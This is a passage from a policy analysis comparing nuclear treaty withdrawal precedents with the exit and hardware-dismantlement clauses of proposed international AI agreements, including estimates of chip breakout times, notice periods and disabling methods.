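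*Major Proposals to Strengthen the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty* (Harvey, 2010) records how several governments developed these ideas over the next few years. A 2007 European Union paper called for supplied equipment to be dismantled under verification or returned to the supplier. The United States suggested that suppliers include a right of return in their trade agreements, or that the Security Council order the return. Japan and South Korea backed the return of supplies, and by 2009 Russia did too.

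The UN Security Council addressed withdrawal from the NPT in resolution 1887, passed unanimously in September 2009. The Council promised to deal "without delay" with any notice of withdrawal and affirmed that a state remains responsible for breaches it committed as a member. It only encouraged exporters to make the return of nuclear supplies a condition of trade. Ford, writing nearly 29 years after North Korea's first notice of withdrawal, describes the resolution as the only action that had come of all the proposals.

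The broadest proposal came in working paper 47 for the 2015 NPT Review Conference, *Addressing Withdrawal from the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (2015). Its 39 sponsors were the 28 members of the European Union at the time, the United States, Russia, China, Japan, South Korea, Australia, Canada, Norway, Armenia, Belarus and Georgia. The sponsors included all five permanent members of the Security Council.

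The sponsors did not try to amend the NPT. They proposed steps to follow a notice of withdrawal:

- The three months would run from the day the state sent its formal notice, and no earlier statement could shorten them.
- NPT members and the Security Council would hold consultations.
- The IAEA's board would meet as soon as possible to seek a final inventory of everything under safeguards in the country.
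- Suppliers could require the state to return or dismantle what it had received from abroad.
- If a supplier made no such request, or could not take the items back for technical reasons, they would stay under safeguards for life.
- Members would consider a policy of sending no further nuclear supplies.

The first step would have closed the loophole that North Korea used in 2003. The provision on dismantlement is weaker than it looks, because it says only that suppliers "could" develop ways to require it, which would have left each supplier free to do nothing. The safeguards fallback is better designed. It ties inspections to the equipment, so they would continue after the state withdrew. It also covers material derived from the supplies, such as plutonium from imported fuel. The equivalent in an AI agreement would be a claim on both the imported chips and the models a state had trained with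 them.

Even a binding version would have recovered little from North Korea. The Soviet Union had supplied a small research reactor and trained North Korean scientists. But Bunn and Rhinelander point out that the reactor that produced North Korea's plutonium was a copy of a British one whose design was public, and that the uranium probably came largely from the country's own mines. AI suppliers are in a stronger position because very few countries could manufacture an advanced chip even if they had the design.

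### Why the proposals stalled

NPT review conferences work by consensus, so any member can block a decision. Iran dismissed withdrawal as a minor issue compared with the nuclear powers' failure to disarm. The Non-Aligned Movement, a group of about 120 mostly developing countries, rejected a UN panel's suggestion that notice of withdrawal should trigger an immediate inspection, saying the NPT did not provide for it. Indonesia warned that a Security Council with five vetoes could be biased. Belarus was the only member of the movement to sponsor working paper 47.

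Ford, the US State Department's senior official for non-proliferation until January 2021, attributes the resistance to concerns about fairness. Many non-aligned states see the NPT as a bargain in which they gave up nuclear weapons and the five nuclear powers failed to give up theirs. Making it harder to leave would lock them into that bargain. He thinks their view is mistaken but sincere. He has more sympathy with the objection that it is unfair to change the terms of exit after states have joined. He also accepts that a country facing conquest might have good reason to withdraw.

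Ford also blames Russia and China, arguing that they tolerate the spread of nuclear weapons when it mainly threatens the United States and its allies. China's conduct over North Korea supports his argument, but both countries sponsored working paper 47. A likely explanation is that they could accept a text that left each case to the supplier and the Security Council, where they have vetoes, but not one that imposed automatic consequences on a friendly state.

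Pierre Goldschmidt, who ran IAEA safeguards when North Korea left, proposed a way to avoid such vetoes. According to Ford, he urged the Council to decide in advance that any notice of withdrawal is a threat to peace, or at least any notice from a state that the IAEA has found in breach. Safeguards on a withdrawing state's sensitive plants would then become irreversible. The Council would first have to pass that resolution, and it has not.

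The 2015 review conference ended without an agreed document, so it endorsed none of the proposals in working paper 47. Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, observes that the meetings of 2015, 2022 and 2026 each deadlocked over a single regional issue, most recently Iran. The Vienna Group of Ten's *Addressing "Vienna issues"* (2024), submitted for the 2026 conference, still listed "discouraging withdrawal" among its topics. AP's *Conference at UN to review nuclear nonproliferation treaty fails to reach agreement* (2026) reported that the 191 parties could not accept even a watered-down text at that conference.

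Negotiators of an AI agreement could avoid the complaint about changed terms by putting the exit duty in the original text, but the complaint about unequal treatment would be harder to avoid. Under the MIRI draft, the United States and China would oversee the dismantling of any other country's data centres. Smaller states have resisted a much milder arrangement under the NPT for two decades.

### Iran's threat to leave

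Iran may soon become the second state to announce its withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, and in February 2026 the United States and Israel began a wider war against it. Iran has enriched uranium to near weapons grade and, as of the May conference, had not let inspectors into the bombed sites.

In September 130 Iranian members of parliament called for full withdrawal from the NPT under Article X, according to Tehran Times' *130 Iranian lawmakers call for legal process to withdraw from NPT*. Euronews' *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026) covered a parliamentary debate on the question on 13 November. Later that month the head of parliament's national security committee said parliament was ready to pass an exit law quickly if the leadership decided to leave. Kommersant's *Парламент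 Ирана готов «в кратчайшие сроки» выйти из ДНЯО*, a Russian report of his remarks, adds that exit bills are already registered and that the Kremlin does not want Iran to leave.

If Iran left the Non-Proliferation Treaty, Article X would require only that it give three months' notice and explain its reasons. Iran would not have to surrender its enriched uranium or dismantle the centrifuges that enrich it. Giving suppliers the right to demand their exports back would help only a little. Russia could ask for the fuel it supplied to the Bushehr power plant, but no lawful supplier could reclaim the centrifuges, because Iran got early components from a Pakistani smuggling network and built the later machines itself. Smuggled AI chips would pose the same problem.

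The lawmakers also argue that inspections exposed Iran's facilities to attack. They call international supervision "a tool for identifying and targeting" the sources of the country's power. A government could raise the same fear about an AI agreement, whether or not the lawmakers are right. Under the MIRI draft, a party considering withdrawal would know that its rivals had a register of its data centres.

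### Rights of return in supply agreements

Individual suppliers have gone further than the NPT's members as a group. Since 1978, US law has required civil nuclear cooperation agreements with countries that are not recognised nuclear powers to include a right of return. This right lets the United States demand its material and equipment back if the customer explodes a nuclear device or ends its safeguards agreement with the IAEA. It also covers bomb-usable material that the customer produced with American supplies. Standard safeguards agreements lapse when a state withdraws from the NPT, so leaving the treaty would normally trigger the right of return.

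India never joined the NPT, but in a 2008 agreement it accepted an American right of return, subject to conditions. Before removing anything, the United States must consult India and give special weight to keeping India's reactors running. It must also pay fair market value for whatever it takes, and the costs of removal. A supplier of AI chips could offer similar terms, and a promise of payment would weaken a departing government's argument that it was being robbed.

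North Korea's exit did not test the American right to reclaim nuclear exports, because the United States had never supplied the country with reactors. The United States and Russia have taken back large amounts of highly enriched uranium from research reactors they helped to build abroad, with the host governments' agreement. Those returns show that the shipping and storage can be managed, but they are poor evidence of what would happen if a host government refused.

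Chips would be much easier to return than reactor parts, which become radioactive in use. A crew could unplug the servers and load them onto trucks. But the customer would immediately lose the use of them, so a government determined to build a banned AI system would have a strong reason to block their removal.

### How far the MIRI clause goes beyond precedent

Scher and colleagues are right that the exit duties they propose go further than past withdrawal clauses, at least for the treaties in the table above. The closest precedents come from American supply agreements, resolution 1718 and the proposals for the NPT, rather than from the exit clauses themselves.

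The MIRI duty is still much broader than any of the supply rules. It covers chips and chip-making equipment that a country produced itself, whereas rights of return cover only items supplied from abroad. It applies whether or not a supplier asks, and the state must fulfil it before leaving. Resolution 1718 was equally broad in covering weapons North Korea had built itself, but the Security Council imposed it on that one state, without its consent, after a nuclear test.

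The MIRI draft also cites resolution 1718 to support its rule that a state which has left can still face "protective actions", which can include force. The resolution is weak support for that rule because the Security Council ordered sanctions and did not authorise an attack. The Council also acted under the UN Charter, while the MIRI draft would leave the decision to the parties.

Working paper 47 would let a departing state keep equipment under lifetime safeguards if the supplier did not take it back, while the MIRI draft offers only removal from the country or permanent disabling. An AI agreement could also let a departing state keep chips for ordinary services under permanent monitoring. This would reduce what the state loses by leaving and make joining easier to accept. But the state could expel the inspectors after leaving, as North Korea did.

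## Choosing when the duty applies and how long it allows

A duty to dismantle needs a triggering event and a deadline. Under the MIRI draft, the duty begins when a state gives notice of withdrawal, and the state has twelve months to finish. This is reasonable when one state withdraws on its own, but it would work poorly for an agreement with a fixed end date. In that case, extending the agreement's limits for two years could delay a race about as long as scrapping the data centres would, at far lower cost.

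### Exit terms in the published drafts

Article XV of the MIRI draft gives the agreement unlimited duration and lets any party leave on twelve months' notice. During those months, the departing state must help the Coalition Technical Body and the members of the Executive Council certify that it will be "unable to develop, train, post-train, or deploy dangerous AI systems" after it leaves. (Post-training is further training of a finished model.) It must also move its covered chip clusters and advanced chip-making equipment abroad, into custody approved by the Executive Council, or make them permanently inoperable. Under the same article, departing states acknowledge that cooperating makes others less likely to use force or sabotage against them. Scher and colleagues explain that the other parties consider a state that leaves to have given up its right to AI infrastructure, and that it must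 negotiate separately for softer terms.

The hardware duty alone cannot guarantee everything the certificate must confirm. On a literal reading, the dangerous systems include any model above the agreement's thresholds. That covers many models that companies trained before the agreement and that members may keep running. But a departing state may keep clusters of up to 16 H100-equivalents, and 16 H100s have enough memory to run a model the size of DeepSeek's V3. Inspectors could not honestly certify that the state was unable to run such a model unless they were sure it had deleted every copy.

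Miotti proposes much less demanding exit terms. A state could leave six months after notifying the UN Secretary-General and stating the extraordinary events behind its decision. It would have given up its largest models when it joined, but would keep all its chips. Finke proposes a shorter agreement with an even shorter notice period and no duty to dismantle anything.

| | MIRI draft | Miotti | Finke |
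|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | Unlimited | No end date | Five years, with a possible two-year extension |
| Who can lift the limits | The Executive Council, by consensus | An international agency, on evidence of safety | The parties, on conditions that a new organisation proposes |
| Notice of withdrawal | Twelve months | Six months | Four months |
| Hardware duty on withdrawal | Remove or permanently disable | None | None |

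### Why Finke prefers a five-year term

Finke compares seven ways of deciding when to relax the limits. He assumes that China and the members of NATO have joined the agreement, while some states with a smaller but real ability to build advanced AI have not. He grades each option on accuracy, verifiability, how much sovereignty the parties keep, and whether earlier treaties offer a successful precedent. An option is accurate if it loosens the limits only when the risks have fallen, even if companies with money at stake try to game the test. It is verifiable if everyone can tell whether the condition has been met.

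He ranks accuracy first, then sovereignty, verifiability and precedent. The ranking depends on his assumption that governments fear AI about as much as they feared nuclear war in the 1960s, and expect large economic gains from AI. Such governments would care a great deal about relaxing the limits at the right moment.

| Basis for relaxing the limits | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
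|---|---|---|---|---|
| No condition at all | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Fixed time limit | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal for extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| One worldwide AI project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Greater preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Conditions to be specified later | Not graded | Not graded | High | Medium |

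These grades are one researcher's judgement, and they are not entirely consistent. Finke rates the precedent for having no condition as low in his text but medium in his table. His main result, that only greater preparedness scores high on accuracy, is still plausible. By preparedness he means safety research and society's readiness for shocks such as cyberattacks and job losses. Nobody has yet defined how much preparedness would be enough.

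Finke therefore postpones the definition. A new organisation would have five years to propose conditions covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption, which would need the parties' acceptance. If the parties could not agree, they could extend the limits for another two years or let the agreement end. His model is the 1985 convention on the ozone layer, under which states mainly promised research and then negotiated binding cuts two years later. For AI he would impose limits first, because the technology moves too fast to be left unrestricted while states study it.

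The weakness of Finke's plan is that the limits lapse unless the parties agree to keep them. A government that wants to resume large-scale training only has to reject every proposal until the term runs out. Under the MIRI draft, the limits instead stay until the United States and China agree to lift them. Finke suggests that the parties could let a chosen group of states decide for everyone, which would stop a small state from holding out. But any such group would have to include the United States and China, so either of them could still hold out.

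### Four months' notice or twelve

Finke bases his notice period on a threat from outside the agreement. He imagines that a state that never joined, and was well behind, obtains enough chips for a training run at the agreed limit and starts building a data centre for them. Members should be able to leave quickly enough to stay ahead of it. For construction times he relies on Epoch AI, a non-profit research institute that tracks large data centres through satellite images, permits and company statements. The fastest planned site of one gigawatt, roughly the output of a nuclear reactor, would take twelve months to build. The fastest completed build of any frontier data centre took about four months, which is the figure Finke uses.

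Most large sites take much longer than four months, needing between just over a year and about 3.6 years from construction to operation, according to GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026). Epoch AI's *AI data centers* puts the time from empty land to operation at under two years for the largest. Epoch normally allows 150 days to fit out a building after the roof is finished, install the servers and connect the network. That stage alone is longer than Finke's notice period, so four months is a worst-case figure.

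It is also the wrong measure if the limit is as low as the one in the MIRI draft. About 100 H100s could perform 10^24 FLOP in four months, on the assumptions used earlier for sixteen chips. They would cost about $3 million and fit in an existing data centre, so the rival would not have to build a new one. Finke assumes a limit close to what one American data centre contributes to a frontier training run, and he warns that construction times would shrink if the agreement restricted smaller sites.

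Scher and colleagues chose twelve months for the benefit of the remaining states. They say this gives the departing state ample time to help with certification, and they cite the Outer Space Treaty, which also requires a year's notice. They do not estimate how long the work would take, but their entry rules offer a rough guide, since they give parties 120 days after the agreement takes effect to gather covered clusters into declared facilities. If that is realistic, a cooperative state with a complete register could probably clear its data centres in a similar time. That would leave eight months to deal with chip factories, find custody abroad for the hardware and check that nothing was missing.

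Choosing a period between the two would not reconcile them. A state that leaves to outpace a rival needs its chips, so a duty to surrender them would defeat Finke's purpose however short the notice was. Negotiators therefore have to decide what purpose withdrawal should serve.

Finke's own reasoning supports the longer period. He would omit the withdrawal clause if no outsider had a realistic chance of building frontier AI, and the MIRI plan is designed to create that situation by recruiting nearly every state and denying chips to the rest. If an outsider got close anyway, the members could amend the agreement to raise the limit together, instead of leaving one by one. Inspectors would then stay in place, and no member would have to guess what the others were doing. Four months is also shorter than the notice required by most of the 86 agreements that Koremenos and Nau analysed in *Exit,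 No Exit* (2010), where it falls at the 28th percentile.

A long notice period also gives a country time to change its mind. The United States gave notice in November 2019 that it would leave the Paris climate agreement. Its exit took effect a year later, the day after a presidential election, and the new president rejoined within four months. A dismantlement duty makes such a reversal much more expensive, because a government elected in the eleventh month could revoke the notice but could not restore chips that its predecessor had crushed.

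Drafters could reduce this problem by putting the reversible steps first. Inspectors would seal the clusters, then the state would ship them abroad, and destruction would come last. The sealed stage should be short because a government could break the seals and restart its machines within days. Custody abroad is a better stage at which to wait because the chips are still intact but out of the government's reach.

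### Which endings should start the clock

If an agreement succeeds, dismantlement is probably unnecessary, but the parties could be wrong about having succeeded. Finke describes a trial in which testers spent a combined 3,000 hours trying to make an AI system produce harmful material. None succeeded on all ten test cases. When the developers opened the system to the public, several people succeeded on all ten within five days. Parties that had relaxed their limits after the first result would have done so too early. A cautious agreement would loosen the limits in steps, as Finke envisages, and keep the exit duty in force until the parties had lifted them all.

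Success might also free only some developers. Scher and colleagues, for example, suggest a single monitored AI project, and Finke assumes that everyone outside it would remain restricted. A state that left the agreement at that point would be as dangerous as one that left earlier, so it should face the same duty. Chips that national programmes no longer needed could go to the joint project, which would be easier to ask of their owners than scrapping them.

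A duty that starts when the agreement expires is harder to justify. Parties that still feared a race would prefer to extend the limits, because that costs less than destroying chips, and parties that no longer feared one would see no reason to destroy anything. So the duty would matter only when some governments wanted to extend the limits and others refused.

The duty could put useful pressure on talks to extend the agreement, since every party would lose its data centres if they failed. But the pressure would be uneven. If an extension needed everyone's consent, a country with hardly any chips could threaten to block it and demand large concessions from the United States or China. A government that secretly planned to ignore the duty would have the strongest bargaining position, because its rivals would lose their data centres if the talks failed, while its own kept running.

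Such a duty would also cause only a modest delay unless it covered chip factories. If the factories kept working, states could start again as soon as the limits ended. A new gigawatt site would take one to 3.6 years, on the figures above. An empty building that still had its power supply and cooling might need only about five months once the chips arrived, if Epoch's allowance for fitting out is a fair guide. Scher and colleagues' estimate of a decade or more applies only if the factories go too. Finke's two-year extension would achieve about as much as emptying the data centres, and the machines could keep running ordinary services in the meantime.

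It is better for the limits to continue automatically unless the parties vote to end them. If governments insist on a fixed end date, they should decide at least a year beforehand whether to renew the agreement, so that any dismantling happens while inspectors still have access.

When a country withdraws, the duty to dismantle has a clear purpose, which is to protect the remaining parties while they are still bound. But it falls on the government least willing to perform it. A country that leaves because the limits are hurting its economy might accept payment for its chips, but one that leaves to build superintelligence would have strong reason to delay, because it would be giving up the means of doing so.

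The Executive Council must also approve the foreign custody, and it acts by consensus. Unless the agreement suspended a departing member's vote, the United States or China could reject every proposed location for its own chips. It would still have to disable them permanently instead, but it could spend months arguing about where to send them.

The MIRI draft also allows the Executive Council to make a state give up AI hardware during the agreement if the Council finds that the state has broken the rules. The draft sets no deadline for giving up the hardware. A state under such an order could give notice of withdrawal and claim the full twelve months, so the text should provide that giving notice does not change the deadline set by an earlier order.

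### Preparing for a date everyone knows

Finke recommends a fixed term but raises a serious objection to it. If AI developers are confident that the agreement will not be renewed, they can spend its last years preparing for a burst of development. The parties might have to extend the limits to cover these preparations, which would make the agreement harder to enforce. A fixed end date would also give lobbyists a single decision to concentrate on.

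Construction times suggest that this could begin well before the agreement ends. Builders would have to break ground about seventeen months into a five-year agreement to have a data centre that takes 3.6 years to build ready on the last day. Those with a twelve-month design could wait until the end of the fourth year. Much of this work could be legal. The MIRI limits, which Finke largely assumes, let chip factories keep producing as long as the new chips go into monitored facilities, and the parties may build as many of these facilities as they like. Japan similarly designed the Yamato while the naval limits still applied.

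Other governments would see the construction, since Epoch's researchers can track it with satellite images and public permits. But they might not know whether a large new site was for ordinary AI services or for a race, so a cautious rival would start building its own. Each state that expected a rush in the final year would then have a reason to begin the year before.

A duty to dismantle at expiry would remove some of this incentive, because nobody gains much by filling a data centre with chips they will have to surrender. States could still train engineers, plan training runs and put up empty buildings with power connections. A ceiling on each state's total number of chips would be a simpler remedy. It would apply from the start and would not depend on anyone destroying working equipment on the last day.

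An agreement of unlimited duration avoids a common deadline, but it lets a state prepare to withdraw on a date that only it knows. A government could expand its monitored data centres for two years, citing demand for ordinary services, and then give notice. The register of covered clusters would show the growth but not the plan to withdraw. A ceiling on chip numbers would help here too, and would leave the state with less hardware to remove during its notice period.

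### Whether strict terms keep states from joining

A government may refuse to join an agreement that it can leave only by surrendering its data centres. Research on exit clauses gives some reason to think strict exit terms need not deter governments from joining. Koremenos and Nau found that agreements whose members had strong incentives to cheat were more likely to have long notice periods. States evidently accept slower exits when they worry about what their partners might do.

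Peacock, Morin and Tremblay-Auger (2020), in *How withdrawal provisions affect multilateral environmental agreement signature preferences*, tested whether long notice periods for withdrawal attract or deter members. They examined 619 environmental agreements and the states that signed them, mainly between 2004 and 2014. States were more likely to sign agreements with relatively long notice periods, although few agreements had them. The underlying theory is that a right to withdraw protects a state against unwelcome surprises, while a long notice period protects it from partners who might leave suddenly. Both protections would matter in an AI agreement.

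But this evidence concerns only waiting, and the MIRI clause would also make a state lose thousands of AI chips. Peacock and colleagues note that a 24-month notice period burdens a state little more than a 12-month one, but losing that many chips is plainly a much greater burden. They also found that states prefer exit clauses similar to ones they have signed before, and suggest that legal advisers grow comfortable with familiar wording. The MIRI clause has no close equivalent in earlier treaties. Given states' preference for familiar clauses, its twelve-month period and "extraordinary events" wording would help win signatures, but its hardware duty would probably lose some.

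Scher and colleagues answer that staying outside would be worse. Members could keep using AI chips under supervision, which they describe as a positive incentive to join. Outsiders would face export controls on chips and chip-making equipment, possibly sanctions, and, as a last resort, sabotage or attack if they tried to build superintelligence. A state deciding whether to join would compare having chips that it might one day have to give back with having very few.

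That answer is convincing for countries that import their chips, provided the coalition already exists. It does not work for the United States and China, because without them there is no coalition to impose the penalties. Each would have to accept the duty because it also binds the other. An American president who feared a sudden Chinese exit might agree to make exit costly for both. The bargain would appeal less to whichever country expected to want to leave first or had more hardware to lose.

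### Dismantling at the start, gradually or at exit

The parties could avoid relying on a departing state to cooperate by destroying the chips and chip factories when the agreement begins. Scher and colleagues preferred to rely on inspections, and early destruction would also remove the main incentive their proposal offers states to join, which is supervised use of AI chips. Early destruction is more attractive to those who have less trust in the inspections or think a departing state is less likely to cooperate.

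A gradual reduction would spread the cost. Members could agree to replace only some of the chips that wear out, so the total would fall each year and breakout times would slowly grow. Owners would get most of the useful life from equipment they had already bought. But the protection would be weak in the early years, and the remaining chips would become more valuable as the supply shrank, tempting owners to hide some.

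Leaving all the work until exit demands the least of states while the agreement lasts and is probably the easiest version to sign, but the work must then be done in the twelve months after trust has broken down. The MIRI draft sets no targets within that year, so a state could do nothing for ten months and still claim that it intended to finish on time.

The Chemical Weapons Convention used quotas to handle a similar problem. It required states to destroy 1 per cent of their most dangerous chemical weapons within three years of its entry into force, 20 per cent within five, 45 per cent within seven and all of them within ten. The United States still finished sixteen years after the original final deadline, but the quotas let other members see how far behind it was.

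An AI agreement could divide the notice period in the same way. For example, a departing state might have to clear a third of its covered capacity by the fourth month, two-thirds by the seventh and the rest by the tenth, leaving two months for final checks. It should clear its largest former training sites first, since Scher and colleagues consider those the most useful for a banned training run. Smaller clusters could keep running ordinary services until later in the year. If the state missed the first quota, the other parties would know in the fourth month that it might not comply, and would have eight months to act while it was still legally a member.

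## Taking chips, data centres and chip factories out of use

A state can switch off an AI data centre within minutes and restart it within hours. It loses the use of the hardware only if it destroys the chips or sends them abroad, and even then it could replace them if it kept its chip factories. The MIRI draft requires a departing state to do this work under international oversight, but leaves the approved methods to an annex that nobody has yet written. No published estimates of the work's cost or duration appear to exist, so the figures below are rough judgements unless they come from a named source.

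### Ways to disable hardware

| Method | Time to carry out | Main cost | Time to reverse | Useful computing lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cutting the power | Minutes to days | Lost revenue from idle chips | Hours to days | All AI work, and perhaps other services on the site |
| Storing the chips at home, outside their servers | Weeks | Labour and guarded storage | Weeks | All AI work |
| Removing fast network equipment | Months | New networking | Weeks, once the state has replacements | Large training runs |
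| Licence locks | Years to develop, then immediate | Development and refitting | Immediate with a new licence, otherwise as long as it takes to break the lock | None until the licence lapses, then all |
| Foreign custody | Weeks to months | Transport, and storage or hosting | Depends on the host's consent | All, unless the owner can use the chips remotely |
| Destruction | Weeks to months | The value of the chips | Irreversible, so the state must make or buy new chips | All, permanently |

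Cutting the power is the fastest way to take AI chips out of use, but also the weakest. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe how an operator can either disconnect the whole site from its main and backup supplies or unplug only the AI servers. Disconnecting the site also stops any ordinary computing there, which might include a hospital's records or a bank's payments. The MIRI draft asks parties to keep AI chips apart from other computers where they can, though it acknowledges that this may be more trouble than it is worth.

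Removing chips from their servers slows a restart. AI chips need racks, cooling and networking to run, so chips stacked on a table are plainly idle, as Scher and Thiergart point out. A data centre with 100,000 H100s would hold 12,500 servers of eight chips each. Fifty crews each clearing sixteen servers a day would empty it in about sixteen days. The same crews could put the chips back in a few weeks, so storing them domestically gives other governments little time to react.

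A state could instead leave the chips in place and remove the fast network between them. During training, thousands of chips work on different batches of data and constantly exchange large corrections to the model's weights. Chips that run a finished model exchange far less data, and a group of a few dozen to a few hundred can serve users without fast links to other groups. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing data centres into groups of, for example, 128 chips, with fast links inside each group and very slow ones between groups. They think this is highly feasible within two years. Existing chatbots could keep running, but a single group of 128 H100s could still reach the MIRI limit of 10^24 FLOP in about three months. The method would therefore block only much larger training runs, and advances in training over slow links could make even those possible.

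Licence locks would stop a chip from working unless it regularly received a signed permission from outside the country. Scher and colleagues suggest one version in which several governments must approve each renewal, and another in which the United States and China install kill switches in each other's clusters. Neither is ready to use, and *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) puts controls built into the hardware in its lowest class of readiness, for technologies without working prototypes. Scher and Thiergart estimate that most such designs would take two to five years to develop. They are more optimistic about adding a secure processor to existing chips, possibly in a casing that destroys the chip if anyone tampers with it. Engineers could probably design and test one version in under two years.

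A twelve-month notice period is too short for that work, so the parties would have to develop the locks while the agreement was in force. The locks would also need to be stronger than the usual estimates assume, because a state that had openly left the agreement could attack them without hiding it. Scher and colleagues cite a figure of two to five years to develop locks that could resist a capable state, but it assumes the state would attack in secret because it feared the consequences of being caught.

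Foreign custody puts chips out of reach by moving them abroad, which requires no new technology. Under the MIRI draft, a party must announce any transfer of AI chips 14 days ahead, the Coalition Technical Body must approve it, and inspectors may watch. Moving 100,000 H100s would mean moving 12,500 servers with eight chips each. At about 130 kilograms per server, they would weigh some 1,600 tonnes and fill one or two hundred trucks. The host country could store the servers in a warehouse or install them for use, but running them would take roughly 140 megawatts, and few countries have that much spare data-centre capacity.

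A state that left could keep using its own chips remotely, because the draft does not by itself stop outsiders from renting monitored computing in member countries. This would make foreign custody much easier to accept, since ordinary AI services could continue. Scher and colleagues note that members could also ban remote access, but that would lose this advantage. The host country would also gain a large stock of AI chips that it might misuse, so it would need monitoring too.

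Destruction works only if it breaks the chips themselves. Cutting up an H100's circuit board may leave intact the package that holds its processor and fast memory. Workshops in Shenzhen were already repairing banned Nvidia AI chips in 2025, so a skilled team might recover chips from badly damaged boards. The MIRI draft prohibits salvaging or reselling components unless the technical body allows it. That body could reasonably let owners sell power supplies, ordinary processors and metal frames to recover a little of the cost.

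### How much computing may remain

Even a cooperative state will keep some chips, so the agreement has to set a limit. The limit depends on how long the remaining chips would need for a banned training run:

**time = training FLOP ÷ (number of chips × operations per second per chip × utilisation)**

Utilisation is the share of their top speed that chips reach in practice. It is below 100 per cent because chips spend some of the time waiting for data. An H100 can perform about 1.98 × 10^15 operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so sixteen of them at 50 per cent utilisation perform about 1.6 × 10^16. They would reach 10^22 FLOP in about 630,000 seconds, or 7.3 days. A run of 10^24 FLOP would take a hundred times as long, or about two years.

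| H100s remaining | 10^22 FLOP | 10^24 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 7.3 days | 2 years | 200 years |
| 100 | 28 hours | 4 months | 32 years |
| 1,000 | 2.8 hours | 12 days | 3.2 years |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 28 hours | 4 months |
| 100,000 | Under 2 minutes | 2.8 hours | 12 days |

Training with 16-bit numbers would double all these times. Newer chips handle 4-bit numbers twice as fast as 8-bit ones, but the draft's formula for H100-equivalents does not count this as extra capacity. If developers learned to train large models entirely in 4-bit numbers, sixteen H100-equivalents could reach 10^24 FLOP in one year.

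The percentage of chips that a state has cleared is a poor guide to safety. A state that started with 100,000 H100s and cleared two-thirds of them could still reach 10^24 FLOP in about eight hours. If it cleared 99 per cent, it would need twelve days. Quotas during the notice period would therefore show whether the state was cooperating, but would hardly lengthen its breakout time for a run of that size until the last few hundred chips were gone. Clearing 99 per cent would, however, delay a run of 10^26 FLOP by more than three years. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows what scale of training would become especially dangerous, so a cautious agreement has to plan for the smaller run.

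The draft's allowance of sixteen H100-equivalents also has a gap, because it applies to each set of chips, and sets count as one cluster only if they share a location, have links faster than 25 gigabits per second or work together on a task. A country could therefore have a thousand separate sets of sixteen. Members must not split up clusters to escape the rules or join small sets into larger ones, but a state that had left could gather all 16,000 chips and reach 10^24 FLOP in under a day. It might not need to move them all to one site. Scher and Thiergart warn that several sites with around 5,000 chips each could train a model together. The exit clause should therefore limit the total number of AI chips left in the country as well as the size of each set.

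### How better algorithms shrink the safe remainder

Sixteen chips become more dangerous as researchers learn to train equally capable models with less computing. How fast this happens is very uncertain. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) estimates an improvement of roughly twofold to sixfold a year, based on a 2024 study. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, pools four estimates and gets about 2.5-fold a year, with a range from 1.5-fold to 7.5-fold. The main estimate measures the computing needed to run a model at a fixed score on a science test, so the pooled figure is only a rough guide to progress in training.

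*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) measures training directly. It first estimates how much a model improves when its developer uses more computing but the same methods, then attributes the remaining improvement over time to better methods. Its central estimate of the gain from better methods is sixfold a year, but this depends heavily on the models used in the first step. One generation of Meta's Llama models gives fourfold and a later one gives twentyfold. The estimates range from no improvement to fiftyfold.

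The next table applies these rates to sixteen H100s, which would take two years to train a model that needs 10^24 FLOP today. It shows how long they would take to train an equally capable model later.

| Yearly efficiency gain | Basis | Two years from now | Five years from now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | Low end of Tadepalli's range | 11 months | 3 months |
| 2.5-fold | Tadepalli's central estimate | 4 months | 1 week |
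| 3-fold | Estimate cited by Scher and colleagues | Under 3 months | 3 days |
| 6-fold | Central estimate of Ho and colleagues | 3 weeks | 2 hours |

These rates come from years when companies could research freely and had more chips every year. Progress would probably be slower under an agreement that restricted both research and chips. It may also be slower for small training runs. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) estimates that efficiency at 10^16 FLOP may have improved only about twentyfold in ten years, or 35 per cent a year. But the runs that matter here are at least a million times larger, and at large scale the same paper finds a gain of about 3,360-fold. Most of that gain came from a single change, the switch to the transformer design. Average rates are therefore of limited reassurance, because a comparable discovery could remove most of the safety margin at once.

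To keep the two-year margin at Tadepalli's central rate, the parties would have to lower the allowance from sixteen chips to six after one year and to one after three. Inspectors would then be looking for individual graphics cards. Barnett and colleagues place monitoring consumer computers in their lowest class of readiness, so a limit that low would be very hard to enforce. Dismantling hardware can therefore delay a determined state for some years, but not indefinitely while research continues.

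Chips that only run existing models could also speed up that research. Tadepalli models what happens when AI systems do AI research on a fixed stock of chips. In the model, progress keeps accelerating only if the systems can take over new research tasks fast enough and each doubling of research effort at least doubles their efficiency. The estimated return is 1.07, just above the 1 needed to meet the second condition. Both conditions hold in 49 per cent of simulations, though Tadepalli warns against reading this as a probability. Having fewer chips slows progress in the model but does not determine whether it eventually keeps accelerating. However, the model leaves out the chips needed for training and experiments, which dismantlement would also remove, so it probably overstates what a state could achieve with a small remaining stock.

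### Chip factories

A state that destroys its chips but keeps its factories can soon start again. Barnett and colleagues cite a 2025 forecast that the world's AI computing would grow tenfold in two years. At that pace, factories would produce as much computing in about seven months as existed at the start. Output under an agreement could be much lower, because the MIRI draft lets the Executive Council limit yearly production to replacements and modest growth. But even a factory that made 1,000 H100-equivalents a month would produce enough chips in one month to complete a 10^24 FLOP training run in twelve days.

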